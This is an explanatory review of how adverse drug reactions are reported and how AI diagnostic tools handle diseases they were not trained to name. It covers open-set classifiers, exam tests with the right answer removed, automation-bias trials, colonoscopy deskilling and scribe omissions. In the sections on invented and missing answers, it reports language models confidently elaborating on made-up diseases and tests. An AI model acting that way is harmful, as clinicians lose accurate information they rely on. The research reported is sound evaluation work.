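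Other counts also suggest that individual reports remain important. According to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous reports. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9% of which were based on epidemiological data, meaning studies of health in groups of people. Most of those studies tested a suspicion first raised elsewhere. These figures are getting old, and automated searches of health records, such as those in the FDA's Sentinel System, may since have changed how much agencies rely on individual reports.

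### Whether the signals were right

Reports are useful only if enough of the resulting signals are real. In *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), Dhodapkar and colleagues followed the 603 potential signals that the FDA published from its reports between 2008 and 2019, about 48 in a typical year. By the end of 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 of them and acted on 322 of those (78%), nearly always by changing the label.

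This record is in effect the FDA's assessment of its own work, so Dhodapkar and colleagues looked for published studies of the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant research on 57 signals that the FDA had resolved, and for 17 of these (30%), at least one study supported the agency's decision. They suggest that the FDA either had evidence it did not publish or needed to investigate more thoroughly.

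A label change that lacks support may still be correct. About 70% of the 1,712 publications found were case reports or small series, which are poorly suited to confirming anything, and for a rare reaction there may never be enough patients for a good study. Still, the findings leave it uncertain how many of the label changes were correct, and so how many true discoveries would be lost if reports became scarcer.

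Signals from statistics alone have an even weaker record. Researchers outside the agencies now publish many disproportionality analyses, partly because anyone can download the data. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, found 56 suspected new reactions in such papers but no later study that had properly tested any of them, although other papers had cited these analyses a median of seven times. Loke had found in 2006 that most published case reports also went untested, so the shortage seems to be of people to test suspicions, whether a person or a program raised them. Software that produced ten times as many signals would not help much unless somebody also tested more of them.

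### How many reactions nobody reports

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) is the standard source on how many drug reactions go unreported. It reviews 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers searched intensively for reactions in a group of patients and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share that had not was 94% across all the studies, and 85% in studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug.

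At the median under-reporting rate of 94%, 12 reports represent about 200 reactions. Under-reporting doesn't necessarily distort disproportionality analysis, because if clinicians fail to report the same share of every kind of reaction to every drug, the counts shrink but the ratios stay the same. The ratios become misleading when reporting is uneven, for instance when publicity about one drug prompts a rush of reports.

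The 94% figure also overstates the loss for discovery, because it includes many reactions that are already well known. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which about 76% of physicians said that one reason they didn't report a reaction was that it was well known. The reactions most likely to prompt a report were serious, previously unknown and due to a new drug, which are the ones that matter most for discovery.

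But doctors may not report every drug reaction they intend to. In Canada, according to Aung and colleagues, only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis reached the national reporting programme over six years. This condition, which is usually a reaction to a drug, makes the skin come off in sheets, so the cases are very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Low reporting rates are not inevitable, though. Staff at one Australian hospital reported 72% of severe skin reactions.

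None of these rates can separate reactions that nobody suspected from those that somebody suspected but did not report. This distinction matters a lot for predicting the effect of AI. Suppose that clinicians suspect 100 of the 200 reactions and report 12. If AI halved the number they suspected but made reporting easy enough to double the share they reported, 12 reports would still arrive, and there would be room for many more. If clinicians instead suspect only 20 and report 12, easier reporting could add at most eight reports, and anything that made clinicians less suspicious would do serious harm.

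### Why clinicians don't report

Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler (2026), in *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists*, analysed a 2024 survey of 834 physicians and 274 pharmacists in Switzerland. Swiss law requires both professions to report serious or previously unknown drug reactions, but about half of the respondents (51%) had ever reported a reaction. An earlier study had found that physicians and pharmacists reported only 5% of the reactions that put people in hospital.

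More surprisingly, 45% said they had never suspected or diagnosed a reaction, although half of the respondents had been working for 20 years or more. This is hard to believe of any doctor who prescribes antibiotics. Some respondents probably took the question to mean something more formal than a passing suspicion, since almost as many had reported a reaction (562) as had suspected one (589). But if even a fraction of the 45% meant their answer literally, some reactions go unreported because doctors don't recognize them.

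The reporting form is also a problem. Respondents were typically willing to spend at most ten minutes on a report, about the minimum a standard report takes, and 35% would spend no more than five. About 43% considered reporting time-consuming, and 24% had legal concerns. Among physicians, 41% were unfamiliar with the system. Hardly any respondents thought reporting was pointless. But only about 2% of the country's physicians and pharmacists answered the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

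Clinicians in other countries give similar reasons for not reporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries and sorted the reasons using a list that William Inman, a British drug safety specialist, began in 1976 as the "seven deadly sins" of reporting. Ignorance of what to report or how appeared in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, which includes lack of time, in 85%. The belief that a drug must be well understood by the time it goes on sale appeared in 46%. Training helps, but García-Abeijon and colleagues note that its effect wears off.

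Software could reduce much of the ignorance and lethargy, since it can show doctors which reactions to report and fill in most of the form. Two other reasons are more troubling. In 45% of the studies, clinicians feared looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion, and in 34% they thought it nearly impossible to be certain that a drug was responsible. A doctor with these doubts may be even less willing to report if a program has just offered a plausible alternative diagnosis. If the program instead described the suspicion as reasonable, the doctor might gain confidence, so the wording of its answer could matter as much as its accuracy.

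More reports would help, and so would better ones. Aung and colleagues found that the quality of reports varied widely. In one Brazilian study, only 4.4% of 999 reports contained enough information to judge whether the drug was responsible, while some studies from Sweden, the Netherlands, Norway and India rated between about half and nearly all of the reports as well documented. In a Spanish study of 824 serious reactions, 17.5% of reports did not give the time between taking the drug and falling ill. An ambient scribe could supply this information by keeping the dates in the note.

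### One American database instead of seven

The FDA began merging its reporting databases into one Adverse Event Monitoring System in 2026. According to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, the system opened on 11 March with reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food on one public dashboard. The FDA planned to add medical devices, human food, dietary supplements and tobacco products by the end of May. It previously handled about 6 million reports a year in seven databases that cost $37 million a year to run. It expects the merger to save about $120 million over five years.

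A single database should make some harms easier to find. Previously, if a supplement interfered with a prescription drug, reports could have gone to different systems depending on which product the patient blamed. The FDA also mentions AI tools for removing personal details and digitising documents, clerical jobs that take up staff time but require little medical judgment.

The new system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so a doctor puzzled by a reaction can check at once whether others have reported it. Nearly two thirds of the Swiss respondents said this kind of information would help them when reporting a reaction. Anyone who finds earlier reports of the same odd symptom has a good reason to add another. But the first few reports could also prompt copycat reports and give a widely used drug a bad reputation as quickly as Debendox got one.

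The merger does not remove the data's weaknesses. The FDA warns that the database contains duplicate and incomplete reports, that the reports are unverified, and that they cannot be used to calculate how often a reaction occurs. Three reports of a reaction may describe three patients, or one patient whose reaction the doctor, pharmacist and drug manufacturer each reported.

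## Tests of AI on diseases it was not trained to name

The FDA's coders can enter the symptoms of a disease that has no name, but most image classifiers are closed-set models, which must assign every case to one of the categories they learned in training. Researchers have tried since at least 2019 to build medical software that recognises when a case belongs to none of its categories, and more recently they have given language models similar tests. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to measuring whether a widely used tool would hide a new disease. But nearly all of them use known diseases that the researchers left out of the training data, or exam questions that they altered, and a new disease could be harder to recognise.

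### Why a new disease gets an old name

A classifier might be trained to recognize three diseases on chest scans. It gives each disease a raw score for how strongly a scan shows the features it has learned to associate with that disease, then converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. For raw scores *a*, *b* and *c*, the first percentage is e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b* + e^*c*), and the other two follow the same pattern, so the three always add up to 100%.

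| Patient | | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Sarcoidosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pneumonia | Raw score | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| | Percentage | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| New disease | Raw score | −1 | −6 | −7 |
| | Percentage | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The patient with the new disease gets low raw scores for all three diseases. But softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, which are the same for both patients, so the classifier outputs 99.1% for pneumonia in both cases. That figure means "most like pneumonia, out of these three", but a busy doctor could read it as "almost certainly pneumonia".

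Some new diseases would get a lower percentage. If the raw scores for the three labels were close together, each label would get about 33%, which at least looks doubtful. Some classifiers score each disease separately, so their percentages don't have to add up to 100%. They can give every listed disease a low score, but they may then report that the patient is healthy.

### Letting the software refuse

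Open-set recognition means classifying known categories while detecting cases that belong to none of them. The simplest method is a confidence threshold, where the classifier gives a diagnosis only if its top percentage is above, say, 95%, and otherwise refers the patient to a doctor. This catches cases where the percentages are spread across several diseases, but it would miss the new disease in the table.

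*Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) compared a threshold with an explicit "unknown" class. The researchers simulated patients with five to eight symptoms each, using the knowledge base of an old diagnostic program that covered 830 diseases. They trained their software on 160 very common diseases, then tested it on new cases of those and on cases of 160 unfamiliar diseases, chosen because their symptoms closely resembled those of the common ones. To create the "unknown" class, they also trained the software on a few cases of 160 further diseases, as examples of what it should refuse to name.

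When the researchers let the software misname 10% of the unfamiliar cases, it correctly diagnosed 75% of the common ones with a threshold and 79% with the "unknown" class. With the "unknown" class, it reached 96% only when they let it misname 30% of the unfamiliar cases.

In a clinic, the stricter setting would create a lot of work for specialists. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a new disease. The software would fail to diagnose about 2,100 of the others, and most of these failures would probably be refusals. (In a related experiment that combined models from several simulated sites, 98% of the failures were refusals.) A specialist would have to review about 2,000 patients with ordinary diseases for a 90% chance of finding the one with the new disease.

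This drawback also appears in data from real patients. In *OpenClinicalAI*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained software to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing, then added people with milder memory problems to the test, a group absent from the training data. A standard brain-scan classifier was almost perfect when everyone either had Alzheimer's or was healthy. With the extra group and a 95% threshold, it correctly identified only 55% of the Alzheimer's patients and 33% of the healthy people, and it still misdiagnosed 11% of the unfamiliar group.

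Huang and colleagues built a system that did much better, with figures of 85%, 81% and 6%. It could request more tests, and classified a patient as unknown only after trying to fit them into a known category. As a result, 34% of the unfamiliar patients needed an MRI scan, compared with 12% of the familiar ones. If a hospital set up such a tool to save money on scans, the tool might therefore stop testing before it identified a patient as unusual.

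Other methods, such as OpenMax, measure distance from the training data. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before choosing a label, and OpenMax checks how far that list is from the average for each known disease. This should catch the patient in the table, who is far from all of them. In *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks*, Ge and Wang (2021) tested OpenMax and three other methods on skin, eye and chest images, holding back some of the conditions from training. They set each method to accept as known 95% of the images with known conditions. Random guessing would then also accept 95% of the images with unknown conditions.

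With the fewest conditions held back, OpenMax accepted as known 59% of the eye images and 67% of the skin images that showed unknown conditions. On chest X-rays, the four methods accepted between 88% and 95%, barely better than guessing. OpenMax did far better on photographs of everyday objects, accepting as few as 10% of the unknown ones. One reason is that diseases look much more alike than objects do. Ge and Wang also blame the X-ray labels, most of which came from radiologists' reports without further checks.

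The chest model with OpenMax also accepted about 99% of ordinary photographs as X-rays of known diseases. Ge and Wang suggest that the network had not learned to use colour, since colour doesn't help to tell lung diseases apart. If so, the problem is general, because a network learns features that separate the diseases it was trained on and can ignore the feature that makes a new disease different. The measured distance between the new disease and the known ones is then small because it leaves out that feature.

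An "unknown" class has a different weakness because the software learns what unfamiliar diseases look like from examples of known ones. In the 2019 experiment, the software described every disease with the same 2,052 findings, so if a new disease had caused a sign outside that list, nobody could have entered it.

### Chest X-rays that came back as healthy

In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that judge each disease separately. From a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, they removed every image showing any of six conditions, including collapsed lungs and fractures, and trained a model on healthy patients and three common conditions, such as an enlarged heart. The model usually still reported that something was wrong when a patient had one of the six excluded conditions together with one it was trained on, but it tended to classify the patient as healthy when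 the excluded condition appeared alone.

Shi and colleagues compared this model with one that was also trained on X-rays of the six diseases, but without their names. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For patients who had only unfamiliar diseases, the first model's AUC was lower by 0.028, a fairly small difference. The second model had probably learned that those X-rays were not normal, even though it could not name the diseases. This is encouraging for detecting new diseases that are already present in hospital archives under vague or incomplete labels.

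Shi and colleagues trained a second program to detect unfamiliar diseases from the network's internal numbers, and it reached an average AUC of 0.873. But it had learned from 200 labelled X-ray studies that included the six diseases, and nobody could supply such labels for an undiscovered disease.

More recent image models learn from pictures and text together, so they are not limited to a fixed list of diseases. They place images and words in one shared space, where an image of a disease should land near the disease's name even if the two were never paired in training. *Diagnosis by Composition* (2026) describes a test that held back one of six diseases at a time. Some models matched images against the name of the missing disease. The paper's own model scored each finding that the disease requires, then combined the scores with a "soft minimum", which is high only if all the findings are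 present.

These models still need a person to supply the disease's name or a list of its findings. Nobody has either for an undiscovered disease, so the models are unlikely to pick out the first patient, though they could help doctors find more once someone has described the first few. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) work on the earlier step of detecting unknown diseases, specifically those that resemble known ones. They report better detection than existing methods on three public sets of medical images.

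### When the right answer is missing

A language model's ability to write that nothing fits is useful only if the model does so at the right time. To test this, researchers take multiple-choice questions from medical exams and remove the right answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced it with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. The researchers asked six models to reason step by step through both versions, and all six did worse on the altered version.

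*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 2,382 questions and 23 newer models or model versions, but made them answer immediately, without reasoning. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23.

| Model | Study | Original questions | Right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Bedi and colleagues | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | Bedi and colleagues | 96% | 79% |
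| Llama-3.3-70B | Bedi and colleagues | 81% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Du and colleagues | 79% | 69% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | Du and colleagues | 82% | 66% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | Du and colleagues | 72% | 51% |

The two reasoning models in the first study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. This suggests that working through a case helps a model identify that the options are wrong, though 68 questions are too few to measure how much it helps.

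These tests are in one way easier than recognizing a new disease, because the true diagnosis is already known and the model only has to notice that it isn't on the list. Models often failed even at this. Gemma4-31B-IT noticed the missing answer only about 70% of the time on questions it had originally answered correctly. But the tests may be too harsh in another way. Exam questions nearly always include the right answer, so a model could have learned that "none of the other answers" is usually wrong. A doctor who types an open question doesn't include that option.

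Newer models are much better at noticing when a question cannot be answered correctly. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, found that twelve models gave confident answers even when the correct one was absent. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) used the same 1,373 questions to compare GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model, with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 noticed 68% of missing answers, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1-nano, and recognised 56% of unanswerable questions, compared with 26%. Part of this gain is probably due to model size. GPT-5.5 still expressed high confidence when it was wrong, so a doctor could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to doubt.

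Letting a model decline to answer helps only a little. When Du and colleagues added an "abstain" option to questions that did have a right answer, Gemma4-31B-IT chose it 4% of the time, although it had been getting about 20% of the questions wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed key details from exam questions and sometimes also added an option to abstain. They measured a model's uncertainty by how many answers it had to keep to have a 90% chance of including the right one. Adding the option to abstain generally increased uncertainty much more than removing details did. The models therefore seem to respond more to the question's format than to missing patient details. The 90% guarantee is also based on cases with known answers, so it would not hold for a disease that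 is not among the answer options.

Trusting an answer when several models agree on it has similar limits, since the models' errors overlap. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) gave a group of models evidence against their shared answer. The group changed its answer in 14% to 26.5% of cases when it had been wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% when it had been right. A doctor could therefore learn something by challenging the models' answer, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

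### Diseases that do not exist

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) also tested six models on 300 short case descriptions, each containing one invented test, sign or disease (*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*). The models accepted the invention and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases. The inventions included a blood test for "serum neurostatin", a "cardiac spiral sign" and "Helkand Disease", which one model described as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*).

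A sign of a new disease would be real, unlike these false details, but the model would not have read about it either. The useful reply would be that the model does not recognize the sign. If it instead explains the sign as though it were well established, the doctor has no reason to report it. A prompt warning the models about possible false details cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. The rates don't show how much harm each error could do. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) argues that an invented reference and an invented treatment plan should not count equally, because a clinician might act on the plan.

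In Sweden, the researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease called bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by screens. She described it in blog posts and in preprints by a fictitious author at a fictitious university. One preprint stated that the whole paper was made up. Chatbots offered the diagnosis anyway, and a peer-reviewed article cited the condition as real. She recounts the episode in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, and Smithsonian magazine covered it in *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

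According to Scientific American, the chatbots suggested bixonimania only after ruling out conjunctivitis, allergies and other ordinary causes and hearing about long hours at a screen. A good doctor who had ruled out everything familiar might instead have begun to think the case unexplained.

If a few blog posts and preprints are enough to put a false disease into chatbots' answers, a single genuine case report could put a real one there, perhaps soon after publication. The next doctor with a similar patient would then hear about the disease without having to read the journal. But a mistaken report would spread just as easily.

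### Known diseases with new causes

All of these methods are designed to detect cases that fit no label, but many discoveries involved correctly labelled cases, such as the pneumonia in the first AIDS patients. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* scores an answer as right whenever it matches the patient's disease, even if that disease is unusual for such a patient.

Most drug harms are conditions that already have names, such as the heart attacks that rofecoxib caused and the leaking heart valves that fen-phen caused. Even a perfect detector of unknown diseases would have missed those patients, because only the cause was new.

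Giving the software more information about the patient does not necessarily solve this. Suppose an infection affects 1 in 100,000 otherwise healthy people with a certain cough. A scan detects every case but also wrongly indicates the infection in 1 in 1,000 of the others. Among 100,000 such patients, the scan will produce about one true positive and 100 false positives. Software that combines a positive scan with the patient's history will therefore put the chance of this infection at about 1% and suggest something more common. That is the best answer for the next patient with the same cough. But if a new disease has begun to make healthy people vulnerable to the infection, the software will attribute the first cases to more common conditions. A program given only the scan would have named the right infection, although it could not have detected that the infection was unusual in that patient.

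The software would be more useful if it reported both that the scan looks like this infection and that the infection hardly ever occurs in such a patient. A doctor could then order a test to settle the matter. Language models are better suited to this than image classifiers because they can take in a patient's history and medicines and explain a conflict in words, but they don't do it reliably. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tested models with questions that start like a familiar case and then depart from it. In one, the patient has no brain, yet GPT-4o took an abnormal brain-wave recording as a sign of possible bleeding inside the skull. Many new diseases would also look like a familiar case except for one detail that doesn't fit.

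### Not knowing, finding no match, and saying what is odd

Consider again the woman who developed numb patches on her hands after starting a new migraine drug. A language model could give her doctor at least three helpful replies:

- "I don't know", because it needs the results of a nerve test before it can answer.
- "This fits no known disease", because it has considered the usual causes of numbness and the pattern matches none of them.
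- A description of what is odd, such as that the patches cross the areas served by different nerves and appeared ten days after the first tablet.

Models can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. *Unanimously Wrong* cites a 2025 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. But in the test by Bedi and colleagues, reasoning models were the best at noticing that every listed answer was wrong. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* likewise treats missing answers and unanswerable questions as tests of separate abilities.

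Developers have made the most progress in training models to answer "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse questions that lack necessary information and identify what is missing. In a medical example, other models guessed at unstated details and chose a diagnosis, while this one pointed out what was missing. That would be valuable in a clinic, but it could also delay a discovery. If a model keeps requesting another test, the doctor may keep assuming that the patient has a familiar disease they have not yet confirmed.

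"This fits no known disease" is a much stronger claim, and a model can rarely establish it with certainty. The exam tests measure only a weak version of this, whether a model can detect that the answer is missing from a short list of options. Describing what is odd may matter most for discovery, because it doesn't require the model to rule out every known disease. Even if the woman's numbness turned out to have a known cause, its timing and pattern would be worth recording, because another doctor could compare them with a second patient's. None of these tests directly scores how well a model describes what is odd about a case.

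### Diseases newer than the model

The most direct test would use diseases that doctors first described after a model's training ended, but nobody appears to have published such a test. The solved cases in Microsoft's diagnostic study are not a substitute. Neither are diseases that researchers withhold from an image classifier, because the people who chose and labelled the images already knew what they were looking for.

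Testing AI on a disease it was not trained to name would be hard. VEXAS syndrome, first described in 2020, would be a good candidate, but a model trained before then would be far too weak to represent the tools doctors use now. Developers could instead train a modern model only on text written before 2020, which would be expensive, and keep it from searching the web. They would need to test it on notes that doctors made before the discovery, because later case reports tend to emphasise the details that turned out to matter.

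The test would also have to include many patients with known diseases, both common and rare. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by calling every patient's illness new. Few new diseases have suitable records, so the result would be imprecise. If a model recognised five out of ten new diseases, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 81%.

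## Studies of clinicians who work with AI

A model that mistakes a new disease for a known one would do little harm if doctors noticed the error. Researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice to test whether they catch it, and have looked for signs that doctors who use AI become less observant when they work without it. These studies use known conditions, such as breast cancer and growths in the bowel, so they provide only indirect evidence about new ones.

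### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with one of the largest effects. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

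Real products are wrong much less often than that, and no patient's health depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Its 44 participants had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points. If the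 errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents chose the correct management in 84% of assessments when a language model's estimate of cancer risk was right, and in 67% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell mainly among residents early in their training.

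All three experiments compared wrong advice with right advice. For discovery, it is more useful to compare wrong advice with no advice, because a doctor without AI has no correct suggestion about a new disease either. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study that made this comparison with ten British breast-screening readers and 60 examinations. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This may be the most relevant result for image software, which often fails to mark a disease it has not learned. However, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

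Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, also included an unaided group. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it produced the same kind of list but the doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could measure how often unaided doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant.

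When the AI assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its list of diagnoses gave one of its leading wrong diagnoses 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who could not see the list. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the list caused less than a third of these errors among doctors who saw it.

In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A senior colleague who says "just a virus" can therefore end an investigation too, but an AI can give the same advice in many more hospitals.

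Evidence from routine care is mixed. In the Swedish screening trial, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer that surfaced between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the other group. Radiologists with AI support therefore did not appear to miss more cancers, in a trial with real patients and a realistic rate of AI errors. But Sánchez also describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation across 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time and had not recognised how poorly it performed. If clinicians can overlook so many missed cases of a common emergency, they could easily overlook a model's failure to detect a disease that nobody has identified yet.

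### What radiologists miss without AI

In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. In the last scan, they had inserted a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

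In 2021 Lauren Williams and colleagues repeated the gorilla experiment with a real disease, which radiologists have more reason to expect on a scan. They asked 50 radiologists to look for lung cancer in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9 centimetres across. Two thirds missed the mass. When the researchers asked 30 radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it. Experience did not predict which radiologists would miss the mass.

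If unaided doctors notice few unexpected findings, as these results suggest, AI can cause fewer additional misses, although halving a low detection rate can still seriously delay a discovery. The instructions also had a very large effect. Software that marks nodules might keep a radiologist's attention on nodules, as the narrow instruction did. It might instead leave more attention for the rest of the scan if it finds nodules so reliably that the radiologist can stop searching for them.

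### Colonoscopy without the AI

A doctor who works with AI every day might also notice less when it is off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this risk at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. It then switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

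The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% after. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

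Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software's marks. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software. If doctors search less of the image, they have fewer chances to see something the software was never trained to mark.

But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall in detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought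 they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, no better than the 28.4% before the software arrived. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the Polish doctors had lost skill only when working alone, their rate with AI should have been higher than 28.4%. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would more easily explain low rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, also hardly changed.

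A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates below can be compared within each country but not between the two.

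| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors showed no lasting gain once the analysis accounted for who did the examinations. The apparent gain arose because some of those with the lowest detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the result is precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a fall from 28% to about 23% is still possible.

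Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, which did not improve their detection, and so may have lost little when they stopped using it. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline after its introduction, although doctors would gain experience over three years anyway.

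Trainees may differ from experts because they are still learning what to look for. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

AI might make doctors less practised at finding polyps without making them worse at finding everything else. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors may shift their attention to other tasks, such as making sure they see the whole lining of the bowel. That could help with discovery. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that deskilling might be worse for sessile serrated lesions, which their study had not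 counted. These lesions look different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to detect, so they would be a better stand-in for an anomaly than adenomas are, though they too are a known condition.

### What scribes leave out

Doctors can notice an anomaly and still lose it if software omits it from the note. In 2024 Annessa Kernberg and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write three notes for each of 14 simulated consultations. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, and 86% of them were omissions. Only about 53% of the details were correct in all three versions. ChatGPT-4 is now an old model and was not designed as a scribe, so current products probably omit much less.

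Commercial scribes still leave things out. In a randomised trial that Paul Lukac and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 238 physicians used one of two scribes or their usual method. Those with scribes reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. These reports may understate the problem, since physicians could report only what they noticed. Omitted symptoms are harder to notice than invented ones, because a doctor has to remember the consultation to realise that something is missing.

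Which details a scribe omits matters a great deal for discovery. If it randomly drops one detail in 20, most patients with a new drug reaction will still have its main symptom in their notes, but if it tends to drop whatever seems unrelated to the diagnosis, that symptom could be missing from nearly all of those notes. Neither study measured whether unusual details were more likely to be omitted than ordinary ones.

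AI could also make notes more alike. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested for this in a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The researchers also found no significant differences in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments.

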